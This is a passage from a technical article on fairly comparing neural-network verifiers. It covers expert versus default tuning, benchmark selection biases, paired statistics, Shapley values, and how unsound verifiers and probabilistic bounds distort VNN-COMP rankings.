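Batch size, the number of pieces a verifier bounds at once, affects how many pieces it can process before the time limit, but not the bound on any piece. Li and colleagues explain that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a GPU, so coarse bounds on very small regions are often enough. If a GPU took 0.1 seconds for any batch of up to 10,000 pieces, a verifier could bound a million pieces in 10 seconds with batches of 10,000, but only 10,000 pieces with batches of 100. The GPU can run out of memory if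 the batch is too large, so the right setting depends on the network and the GPU.

### Expert settings or defaults?

VNN-COMP lets the developers of each tool choose its settings. Kaulen and colleagues state that the 2025 participants did so before the final test sets were public. Some teams choose different settings for each benchmark. NNV's developers, for example, choose which method the tool tries first based on the size and difficulty of the networks. The only per-benchmark adjustment for Agate, a new tool in 2026, was a smaller batch size on benchmarks with large models.

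The argument for expert settings is that they show what a method can achieve. A researcher who runs a competitor's tool may not know which settings matter and may have little reason to search for good ones. If the tool's developers choose the settings, a poor result is less likely to be due to misuse.

The disadvantage is that the result also reflects the developers' skill and effort in tuning, which an ordinary user may not be able to match. Alpha-beta-CROWN has a separate competition version, which its developers say is only for reproducing the competition results. They recommend the main version for everything else. Secret test sets also don't prevent tuning on benchmarks that never change. The ACAS Xu benchmark has the same ten properties and 45 networks each year, so developers can tune their tools on the instances the competition will score.

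Default settings show what someone gets by installing a tool and running it, which is often what a practitioner wants to know. But if one tool's defaults are meant for quick answers and another's for long runs, we learn little about the underlying methods by comparing them at a single time limit. Developers may also have chosen their defaults using the same public benchmarks that the comparison uses.

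A tool can do well without tuning for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no parameter tuning, and it finished second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026. These rankings don't show how much tuning helped the other tools, because the competition doesn't also run them with their default settings.

Konstantin Kaulen designed SuperSimple partly to show what non-experts can achieve without a specialised verification pipeline. On the CORA image benchmark in 2026, it proved 21 properties, compared with 25 for the best tools, so expert settings and more advanced methods could add little there. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that the best tools proved. That larger difference may come partly from tuning and partly from splitting, which SuperSimple doesn't do.

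The 2026 organisers list "the reduction of tool tuning" among their ideas for future competitions. They don't specify how they would do this.

### What automated configuration has achieved

Automated configuration replaces manual tuning with a program that searches for good settings. A common choice is SMAC, which tries some settings, builds a statistical model of how they affect the results, and uses the model to decide what to try next.

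In a 2022 article in the journal *Machine Learning*, König, van Rijn and Hoos tuned the MILP solvers inside two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. No single configuration was much better than the default on average. A configuration could solve one instance 500 times faster than the default but time out on another. The researchers therefore built a portfolio of configurations that run in parallel until one finds the answer.

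For example, suppose the default takes 100 seconds on each of two instances. Configuration A takes 0.2 seconds on the first but times out after 1,000 seconds on the second, and configuration B does the opposite. Each averages about 500 seconds, which is much worse than the default. If they run in parallel and both stop when either finishes, each instance takes 0.2 seconds and uses 0.4 seconds of CPU time.

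The portfolios reduced average CPU time by factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. The exact encoding and its optimum stayed the same, so only speed improved. But under a time limit, a faster solver can decide more instances and look tighter than it did with its default settings. If two MILP-based verifiers differ in running time, we can't rule out solver settings as the cause unless the difference is very large.

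König (2025), in *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, notes that MILP solvers are highly sensitive to their hyperparameters, and that verification problems vary so much that it is hard to find one configuration that suits them all. But tuning doesn't always help. *Adaptive Cut Selection in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2022) used SMAC to tune how the solver SCIP chooses its cuts, measuring performance by the gap between the best solution found and the certified bound. For neural network verification, the tuned rule was much like SCIP's default, which mainly favors the cuts that exclude the current solution by the widest distance.

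Researchers have also applied automated configuration to bounds and verifiers that don't depend on a MILP solver. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose the lines that enclose S-shaped activation functions. The choice of lines changes the certified bound directly, even without a time limit. In 2026, Kaulen and Hoos published work on automated configuration of alpha-beta-CROWN, which has settings for both the bounds and the search.

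### An equal tuning budget

A third way to compare verifiers is to tune all of them with the same budget on one set of instances and then test them on another. This reduces the advantage of a team that had more time to tune, and it doesn't depend on each developer's default settings.

The two sets have to be separate because the best of many configurations may have come out ahead by chance. Suppose a tool has 20 configurations, each with an independent 60 percent chance of solving any instance. On 50 instances, each configuration solves 30 on average, but the best of the 20 will typically solve about 36. On 50 new instances, that configuration would solve about 30. A competing tool that reliably solves 33 would look worse on the first set, although it is better. Real configurations often succeed on the same instances, which makes this effect smaller.

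Equal tuning budgets can mean equal computing time or equal numbers of trial runs. In 100 hours, a tool that takes one minute per run can complete 6,000 runs, while one that takes an hour can complete only 100. Giving both 100 runs would let the slower tool use 60 times as much computing time. Equal computing time better reflects the resources a user needs, but a tool with many settings may need a larger budget to reach its best performance. Testing at two or three budgets would show whether the ranking depends on the budget.

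Reporting the default results alongside the tuned ones lets users decide whether tuning is worthwhile. If tuning takes 100 hours and saves 10 minutes per instance, it saves time overall only after 600 instances.

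## Which networks, inputs and radii make a comparison fair?

Two verifiers' counts of proved instances can differ only because of instances that one proves and the other doesn't. In the two-input network with inputs in [−1, 1], interval propagation proves "y is below t" for t above 4, linear propagation for t above 3, and the two-neuron relaxation for t above 2. The table shows how many of 100 properties each method proves if the thresholds t are spread evenly over a range.

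| Range of t | Interval propagation | Linear propagation | Two-neuron relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 to 12 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 12 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

No range can reverse the order here, but the range determines which methods tie and how large the gaps look. If neither of two verifiers dominates the other, the range can also determine which one ranks higher.

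### Inputs chosen with one verifier

Benchmark designers often remove easy instances to save computing time. VNN-COMP's six-hour cap on each benchmark gives them a strong reason to do so, since 200 images at 100 seconds each take 5.6 hours.

Removing an instance that every verifier proves doesn't change the difference between any two verifiers' counts. But benchmark designers usually don't have every verifier's results, so they filter with one verifier. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of alpha-beta-CROWN did this for the CIFAR-100 benchmark. They picked 100 random test images for each of two networks and left out images that plain CROWN can prove robust, to make the benchmark harder. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18 percent of the total, to help expose false proofs.

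This filter gives plain CROWN a score of zero, and a verifier slightly tighter than CROWN gets credit only for the few proofs it adds. The filter can also reorder two other verifiers. Suppose CROWN proves 500 of 1,000 images. Verifier X proves all of these and 100 more, while verifier Y proves 470 of them and 120 more. X leads by 600 to 590 on the full set, but Y leads by 120 to 100 on the filtered set, because the filter removes the 30 images that CROWN proves and Y doesn't. The filter therefore disadvantages verifiers that reliably prove whatever CROWN proves. Alpha-beta-CROWN is probably one of these, because it builds on CROWN, so the filter doesn't obviously favor the team that proposed the filter.

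The same team filtered its benchmark of vision transformers by removing images that a CROWN-like method easily proves and images for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts finds a counterexample. The remaining instances are better for comparing proofs, but the share that a verifier proves is no longer its certified accuracy. For example, suppose the attack removes 300 of 1,000 images and CROWN removes 400. If verifier A proves 180 of the remaining 300 and verifier B proves 120, their scores are 60 and 40 percent. Their certified accuracies are 58 and 52 percent, assuming that both also prove the 400 easy images. Readers can convert the scores to certified accuracies only if they know how many images each filter removed.

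An unfiltered random sample is safer, and keeping the easy instances usually adds little running time. If the full sample still takes too long, designers can run every verifier briefly and remove only the instances that all of them prove.

### Radii chosen with one verifier

A benchmark can also make every image informative by giving each one its own radius, close to the point where the verdict changes. At a small radius most neurons stay fixed on or off, so the proof is easy, and at a large radius an attack easily finds a counterexample. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) found radii in between for the OVAL benchmark, using binary search with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier. It kept only properties that BaBSR either proved or timed out on.

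Setting each image's radius from one verifier's results biases the comparison for or against that verifier on every image. Suppose two verifiers each have the larger certified radius on half of the images. If we set each image's radius to the first verifier's certified radius, the first verifier proves 100 percent of the images and the second proves 50 percent. Using the second verifier's radii reverses the scores. If we set the radii slightly above one verifier's certified radii, that verifier scores zero.

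Lu and Kumar compared BaBSR with MIPplanet, a MILP verifier, and with their own verifier, which differs from BaBSR only in using a trained graph neural network to choose the splits. They called a property easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 seconds, medium if it took up to 2,400 seconds, and hard otherwise. Each cell below gives the average time and the share of timeouts. The time limit was one hour for the first three rows and two hours for the last, which covers a larger network.

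| Properties | BaBSR | MIPplanet | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 467 easy | 545 s; 0% | 1,499 s; 16.5% | 273 s; 0.2% |
| 773 medium | 1,370 s; 0% | 2,241 s; 43.0% | 592 s; 0.4% |
| 426 hard | 3,128 s; 41.3% | 2,251 s; 46.2% | 1,577 s; 21.6% |
| 300 on the Wide network | 4,137 s; 0% | 5,855 s; 74.3% | 2,368 s; 12.7% |

Lu and Kumar warn that BaBSR's timeout rates on the easy and medium properties aren't comparable with those of the other methods, and they consider the remaining numbers fair. But the selection also affects the times, because difficulty is defined by how long BaBSR takes, and an easy property is one it solves in under 800 seconds. BaBSR's average time more than doubles from medium to hard properties, while MIPplanet's barely changes.

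On the Wide network, BaBSR solved more properties, but the graph neural network took 43 percent less time on average. The best evidence for the graph neural network comes from the easy properties, where it halved the average time even though the selection of properties favored BaBSR.

Radii based on an attack don't depend on any of the verifiers being compared. For example, a benchmark could use 30, 50 and 70 percent of the smallest radius at which an attack finds a counterexample. On some images, the attack may overestimate the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists, but the overestimate is the same for every verifier.

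### Harder versions of the same network

ReluSplitter makes an instance harder without changing the input region or property. It replaces the network with one that computes the same function but has fewer stable neurons (neurons that stay on or stay off over the whole input region). Stable neurons can help a verifier because they make more of the network linear (*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, 2024).

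A small example shows how such a change is possible. Suppose two neurons have the same input z, which ranges over [1, 3], and the output f is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Both neurons are stable and f is always 0. We can replace the first neuron by

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which equals z for every z. Both of the new neurons are unstable, because z − 2 ranges over [−1, 1].

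| Method | Upper bound on f, original | Upper bound on f, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 | 2 |
| Linear propagation, lower slope 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear propagation, best lower slope | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear program on triangles | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-neuron relaxation | 0 | 0 |

Interval propagation loses nothing, so linear propagation's lead over it shrinks. The two-neuron relaxation can still recover the exact answer. A verifier that splits on neurons has more neurons to split, while one that splits on inputs may suffer less. A benchmark of this kind therefore disadvantages verifiers that depend on many stable neurons.

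Kaulen and colleagues report that ReluSplitter's developers made it because they considered many existing instances too easy or too hard to evaluate modern verifiers. The ReluSplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP contains both original and rewritten instances, and the rewritten ones get three times the time limit. Reporting the two groups separately would show how much each verifier depends on stable neurons. The rewritten group alone is weak evidence about the networks that users train, since nobody would normally build a network this way.

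How developers trained a network also affects which verifier looks tightest, so comparisons should report results separately for each training method.

### Seventy-nine networks and default settings

VNN-COMP participants can adapt their tools to the benchmarks. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), König, Bosman and colleagues instead ran each tool with its default settings, as a practitioner might. They collected 79 published networks, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tested 100 images on each. Their main analysis used a radius of 0.012, and a second used nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04.

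The experiments used eight complete verifiers, five on a single CPU core each and three on a GPU, with a limit of one hour per instance. They took about 16 CPU-years and 1 GPU-year in total.

The largest categories were plain ReLU networks without max-pooling, with 2,500 instances for each dataset. On the MNIST networks, at least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308 instances, and all three solved 948. Only one or two verifiers solved the other 1,360, so 54 percent of the 2,500 instances showed a difference between verifiers.

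However, most of this separation had little to do with tightness. BaDNB solved 1,188 of the MNIST instances and failed on 1,312, in every case because of an error such as an unsupported network structure. It never timed out, so it solved every instance it could process. Its average time was 1,760 seconds because König and colleagues counted a full hour for each unsolved instance that another GPU verifier solved. On the instances BaDNB solved, the average works out at about 25 seconds.

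The CPU verifiers had similar trouble with CIFAR-10, where each returned errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances. Comparing bounds requires a separate analysis of the networks that every tool can process, with errors counted separately from timeouts.

### Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

A verifier with a low count may still solve instances that no other tool can. König and colleagues measured this in two ways. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that would become unsolved if we removed it from the full set of tools. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages what a tool adds over all the orders in which the tools could join the set:

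Shapley value of v = (1/n!) · Σ [solved by v and the tools before it − solved by the tools before it],

where the sum runs over all n! orders of the n tools.

Suppose tool A solves instances 1 to 6, tool B solves 1 to 5, and tool C solves 7 and 8.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 5 | 2 |
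| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The three values add up to 8, the number of instances that at least one tool solves. A quicker way to calculate them is to give each instance one point and split it equally among the tools that solve it. A and B each get half a point for each of instances 1 to 5, and A gets a full point for instance 6.

Tools A, B and C solve 6, 5 and 2 instances respectively, and their Shapley values rank them in the same order. But a user who can run two tools should choose A and C, which together solve eight instances, while A and B together solve only six. The tools' marginal contributions are 1, 0 and 2, which ranks C first. No single ranking suits both this user and one who can run only one tool.

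Both measures also depend on which tools take part. If someone entered a copy of A, A's marginal contribution would fall from 1 to 0 and its Shapley value from 3.5 to 2.2, although A would still solve the same six instances.

The next table gives the CPU results of König and colleagues on plain ReLU networks at radius 0.012. "Unique" is the marginal contribution among the five CPU tools. Solved instances include those where a tool found a counterexample, so the table lists the number of proofs separately.

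| Tool | MNIST: solved | Proofs | Unique | Shapley | CIFAR-10: solved | Proofs | Unique | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,675 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 20 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 1,686 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 26 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 995 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 6 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 748 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 20 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 161 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 0 | 86 |

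On MNIST, VeriNet solved the most instances but had the smallest marginal contribution. On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved 12 times as many instances as nnenum, yet nnenum proved more properties. The tools disproved most of the CIFAR-10 properties they decided, so the solved counts there mainly measure how well each tool finds counterexamples.

Two tools can solve more instances than one in the same total computing time. With half an hour each, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 CIFAR-10 instances, while Neurify alone solved 915 in an hour. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, only 18 more than VeriNet alone.

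König and colleagues also compared all eight tools at roughly equal cost by dividing the GPU time limit by 46.9, to about 77 seconds. Over the nine radii on MNIST, beta-CROWN solved 18,907 instances and Marabou solved 9,457, but Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of the eight tools, 44 percent of the total. At radius 0.012 alone, its share was only 6 percent, because it does relatively better at large radii.

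The Shapley values in this joint comparison seem to contain a mistake. VeriNet comes first in one eighth of all orders, and in those it adds all 1,799 instances it solves. Since at most 2,500 instances are solved in total, its share must be at least 9 percent, but the paper gives 3 percent. The solved counts and marginal contributions don't have this problem.

When König and colleagues applied the same measures to the 2022 VNN-COMP results, beta-CROWN was ahead of the other GPU tools in every category. They attribute the difference mainly to the competition's smaller set of 17 image classifiers. Competitors had also tuned their tools to those networks, which may have contributed by reducing errors. Even there, a single ranking hid the fact that different tools solved different instances. On convolutional networks, beta-CROWN solved 312 instances and Marabou only 122, but 36 of Marabou's were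 solved by no other tool, compared with 15 of beta-CROWN's.

### What 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs can resolve

Even a fair selection of inputs leaves some uncertainty, because another random sample would give slightly different counts. Running both verifiers on the same images, known as a paired comparison, reduces this uncertainty a lot. Suppose they give these results on 1,000 images:

| | B proves it | B doesn't |
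|---|---|---|
| A proves it | 590 | 30 |
| A doesn't | 10 | 370 |

A's certified accuracy is 62 percent and B's is 60 percent. Let b be the number of images that only A proves, c the number that only B proves, and n the total. The difference and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n, standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Here d is 2.0 points and the standard error is √39.6 / 1,000, or 0.63 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the evidence favors A.

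If we treated the two accuracies as coming from separate samples, the standard error would be √(0.62 · 0.38/1,000 + 0.60 · 0.40/1,000), or 2.2 points. The interval would run from −2.3 to 6.3 points, and we couldn't tell which verifier was better. Pairing helps because the 960 images on which the verifiers agree no longer add much noise.

The next table keeps the same proportions but changes the number of images.

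| Images | Only A proves | Only B proves | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 on average | 0.1 on average | too few images | too few images |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | −1.9 to 5.9 points | −11.5 to 15.5 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 0.8 to 3.2 points | −2.3 to 6.3 points |

With 10 images, the verifiers would agree on every image about two thirds of the time. With 100, the interval is rough because it depends on only four images, but it clearly includes zero.

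For such small counts, it is better to treat each disagreement as a coin toss and compute the exact probability. If the verifiers are equally good, the probability that all disagreements favor the same verifier is 2/2⁵, or 6 percent, for five disagreements and 3 percent for six. To meet the usual two-sided threshold of 5 percent, A therefore needs at least six proofs that B lacks, even if B has none that A lacks. Six proofs are a difference of 60 percentage points with 10 images, 6 with 100 and 0.6 with 1,000.

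This test can't be computed from totals alone. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its tool, SABRE, solved 33 instances on a traffic-sign dataset, while a rival solved 24. If SABRE solved all of the rival's 24, it wins all nine disagreements and the probability is 0.4 percent. If both tools solved only 14 of the same instances, SABRE leads by 19 to 10 among the disagreements and the probability is 14 percent. Papers should therefore report b and c, or publish the results for each instance.

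Ten images can be more informative if the comparison uses the certified bounds or radii. Suppose A's bound on the margin averages 1.0 higher over ten images, and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.5. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean difference is 0.64 to 1.36. A's bounds are then clearly tighter on average, even if both verifiers prove the same images.

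### Many instances from one network

These calculations assume that the instances are independent. Images tested on the same network aren't independent evidence about networks in general, because a verifier may do well or badly on all of them for the same reason. In an extreme case from the study by König and colleagues, four of the CPU tools returned 1,400 errors on CIFAR-10, exactly the number that 14 unsupported networks with 100 images each would produce.

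A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent instances that would carry as much information. For N instances in groups of m, it is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For 25 networks with 100 images each, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces 2,500 instances to about 229. If every image on a network gives the same result, ρ is 1 and only 25 remain.

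Suppose verifiers A and B run on 100 images for each of five networks.

| Network | Only A proves | Only B proves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | +10 points |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | +8 points |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 points |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 point |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −2 points |

If we pool all 500 images, A leads by 3.0 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.5. If we instead treat the five per-network differences as the data, the mean is still 3.0, but the interval widens to −3.9 to 9.9. The pooled interval applies only to new images on these five networks, so a user with a different network needs the wider one. Adding networks would narrow that interval much more than adding images.

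Testing the same image at several radii creates the same problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a traffic-sign benchmark with 45 instances, made from three networks, three images per network and five radii. The results at different radii are not independent, because a proof at one radius implies the property at every smaller one, and the benchmark has only nine separate pairs of a network and an image. To calculate a confidence interval for such a benchmark, we should keep all the radii for an image together, for example by repeatedly resampling whole images or networks and recomputing the difference each time.

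## How can we tell a tighter bound from a wrong one?

Every measure of tightness so far assumes that the verifier is sound. An unsound verifier can report a bound that the true output can violate, and the measure then counts the error as extra tightness. In the two-input network, the exact maximum of y is 2, so a faulty verifier that multiplies each correct maximum by 0.95 would report an upper bound of 1.9.

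| Measure | Exact verifier | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range of y | 2 | 1.9 |
| Bound on the margin for "y is below 3.5" | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Radius for "y is below 3.5" | 1.75 | 1.84 |
| Gap to an attack bound of 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Claimed proofs of "y is below t" for t = 1.95, 2.5 and 3.5 | 2 | 3 |

The faulty verifier looks better on every row. A program that labeled every correctly classified image robust, without computing any bounds, would get the highest possible certified accuracy.

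### Where wrong bounds come from

Some errors are ordinary bugs. A verifier has to read the network file, interpret the property and implement every type of layer, and a mistake in any of these steps can produce valid bounds for the wrong problem.

Rounding can also make a bound wrong. Single-precision numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A verifier and the program that runs the network may add the same numbers in different orders and get different outputs. A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but its bounds are then slightly looser than those of a verifier that ignores these errors. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on a CPU, and in 2026 the tool competed on a machine with a GPU.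 MILP solvers add their own tolerances to these rounding errors.

Finally, the deployed network may differ from the verified one. It may store its weights at lower precision or run on different hardware, in which case even a correct proof is about a slightly different function from the deployed one.

Researchers have exploited these weaknesses. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples for images that a complete verifier had declared robust. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks with hidden behaviour that a MILP-based verifier missed because of rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of operations in the deployment environment, and these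 networks misled every verifier tested.

The researchers designed their cases to cause failures, so we can't use the results to estimate how often verifiers produce false proofs for ordinary networks. An error of 0.000001 hardly matters when two verifiers' bounds differ by 0.5, but it can change a verdict when the margin is close to zero.

### Why a failed attack can't confirm a claim

If an attack finds an input whose margin is below the claimed bound, the verifier is wrong and the verification gap is negative. If the attack finds no such input, the claim may be true, or the attack may have missed the inputs that refute it. Small errors are especially hard to detect this way. The table shows how likely a test with 100 random inputs is to miss a false claim about the maximum of y.

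| Claimed maximum | Share of inputs that refute it | Chance that 100 random inputs all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 2.6% | 7% |
| 1.99 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 1.999 | 0.025% | 98% |

A gradient-based attack would do much better on this small network, but Carlini and colleagues found in 2017 that such attacks also fail on some inputs.

On the vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. ACT therefore scored 100 and alpha-beta-CROWN 61.5. But the benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. On the ten other benchmarks with results for ACT, it never proved more properties than alpha-beta-CROWN. ACT's reported proofs may still be correct, but the competition provides almost no evidence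 either way.

Each test input can reveal more errors if we also check the values inside the network. Every neuron's value must lie within the range that the verifier computed for it. For example, running the two-input network at (1, 1) gives z1 = 2, so a claimed upper limit of 1.8 on z1 would be wrong even if the final bound were valid. ACT includes a check of this kind. Such a check can detect errors that never affect a verdict, but it can't confirm that a range is correct.

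### Tests with known answers

A more direct approach is to build instances whose answers are known in advance. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced SoundnessBench for this purpose in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*. They trained networks to violate the property at chosen inputs while resisting the usual attacks. If a verifier reports that the property holds for such an instance, the planted counterexample proves the result wrong, even if no attack could have found that counterexample. They reported that the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

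Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 competition version, in which every instance had a counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, and some of its properties appear to be true. This makes it possible to test whether a verifier can prove true properties without also "proving" false ones. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
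|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

At least 45 of the 60 properties are false, yet SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples, so the planted inputs are well hidden from a standard attack. CORA found none either, but it made no incorrect claims. An incomplete verifier can pass this test by answering "unknown".

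Alpha-beta-CROWN lost first place on this benchmark because of its single incorrect result. It solved 59 instances and Vibecheck solved 53, but after the penalty it had 440 points to Vibecheck's 530.

SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino, uses 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas, with 2 to 100 variables, to create verification problems with known answers. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Manino turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer and one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is positive if any input is strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is a set of input values that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists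 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

In 2026, four tools (alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) got all 100 right. SuperSimple had 31 correct proofs, 34 counterexamples and 14 incorrect results. Even its correct proofs are suspicious. SuperSimple doesn't split, and no sound lower bound on the second output can be positive, because that output is at most 0 whenever all inputs are 0 or 1. The first output may not help either. A standard way to encode the clause above is

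ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes this expression 0 for every three-part clause, so the first output would reach 1 even for an unsatisfiable formula. If the benchmark uses this encoding, bounds on the separate outputs can't prove any of the formulas unsatisfiable. The 31 correct verdicts would then have come from slightly wrong bounds, perhaps because of rounding.

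Tests like these can show that a verifier is unsound but can't prove that it is sound. SAT ReLU, for example, has only fully connected layers, so it can't reveal a bug in a verifier's code for convolutions.

### Which counterexamples count?

For most VNN-COMP instances, nobody knows the answer in advance, so the organisers accept a proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. The number of proofs counted as correct therefore depends on which counterexamples the organisers consider valid.

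In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore published two sets of results, a strict one that required a violation in the evaluation environment and another that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001.

| Tool | Incorrect, strict | Incorrect, with tolerance | Proofs, strict | Proofs, with tolerance | Place |
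|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 1, then 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 2, then 2 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 3, then 3 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 | 4, then 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 | 5, then 6 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 | 6, then 5 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 | 7, then 7 |

Each tool lost exactly as many proofs as it gained incorrect results. SobolBox had the third-highest number of proofs under the strict check, ahead of PyRAT, but fell to sixth with the tolerance. It estimates the output range from samples and local searches, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". Ranking the tools by strict proof counts would have made SobolBox look like one of the tightest verifiers.

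A tolerance can also make a correct proof count as an error. The property "y is below 2.0000005" is true in the two-input network, but the input (1, 1) comes within 0.000001 of violating it, so the tolerance would make this input count as a counterexample. This effect probably doesn't explain most of SobolBox's 382 additional errors, because alpha-beta-CROWN and nnenum lost no proofs.

The 2026 organisers tried to avoid both problems. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly. They run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and check the output. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claimed proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against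 a tool that claims a proof. For "y is below 2.00005", a tool that proves the property and a tool that submits (1, 1) would both earn 10 points, although only the first is right.

Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise. The reference run also involves rounding, so a borderline counterexample could be accepted with one version of the software and rejected with another. Always using the same version makes the decision reproducible, but not necessarily correct.

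Counts of incorrect results also need careful reading because they combine false proofs with counterexamples that fail the check. Agate had 955 incorrect results in 2026, by far the most, but its developer, David Shriver, reports that a late bug corrupted the tool's counterexamples, so the total is little evidence about its bounds. SobolBox had only two, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks. But it also got credit for nine proofs there, one more than any other tool, and nobody has shown that the ninth is right.

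### Bounds that hold with high probability

Some methods deliberately give up certainty that their bounds are valid. PT-LiRPA, proposed by Marzari and colleagues, takes its intermediate bounds from random samples. On their example network, it gives a lower bound of −34.4, while CROWN with a lower slope of 0 gives −42. The exact minimum is −33, so PT-LiRPA's bound is valid and much tighter, but the method can't guarantee that validity.

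Marzari and colleagues give two kinds of guarantee. The first says that, with confidence ψ, the bound holds for at least a share R of the inputs in the region. For a single neuron, the required number of samples is

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R).

It takes about 4,600 samples to establish with 99 percent confidence that a bound holds for 99.9 percent of the inputs. The remaining 0.1 percent may include every counterexample. In the two-input network, y is below 1.996 for about 99.9 percent of the inputs, so a claimed maximum of 1.996 would roughly satisfy this guarantee even though it is false.

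The second guarantee covers the whole region, but it relies on assumptions about how extreme values are distributed. It widens each sampled range by a correction. If Y1 and Y2 are the two smallest sampled values, the corrected lower limit is

Y1 − (Y2 − Y1) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where a describes the shape of the distribution near its minimum and p is the permitted chance of error. With a similar correction at the upper end, each neuron's range is correct with probability at least 1 − 2p. For m neurons together, the probability is at least 1 − 2mp. On the example network, the corrected ranges give a bound of about −34.9, still much tighter than CROWN's.

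The permitted chance of error, p, has a large effect on tightness. For 99 percent confidence in one neuron, p can be 0.005. For 99 percent confidence in 1,000 neurons at once, p must be 0.000005, which makes each correction about 1,000 times larger. Researchers can make bounds look almost as tight as they like by raising p, so a comparison that doesn't state it can be misleading.

Errors also add up over a test set. If each proof has a 1 percent chance of being false, 1,000 proofs will include ten false ones on average. A lead of ten proofs over a sound verifier could consist entirely of errors. Rerunning the method with new samples until it finds a proof further raises the chance of error.

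Probabilistic results belong in a separate column. The column should state the error probability, whether it applies to one instance or the whole test set, whether the guarantee covers every input in the region, and what assumptions the guarantee needs.

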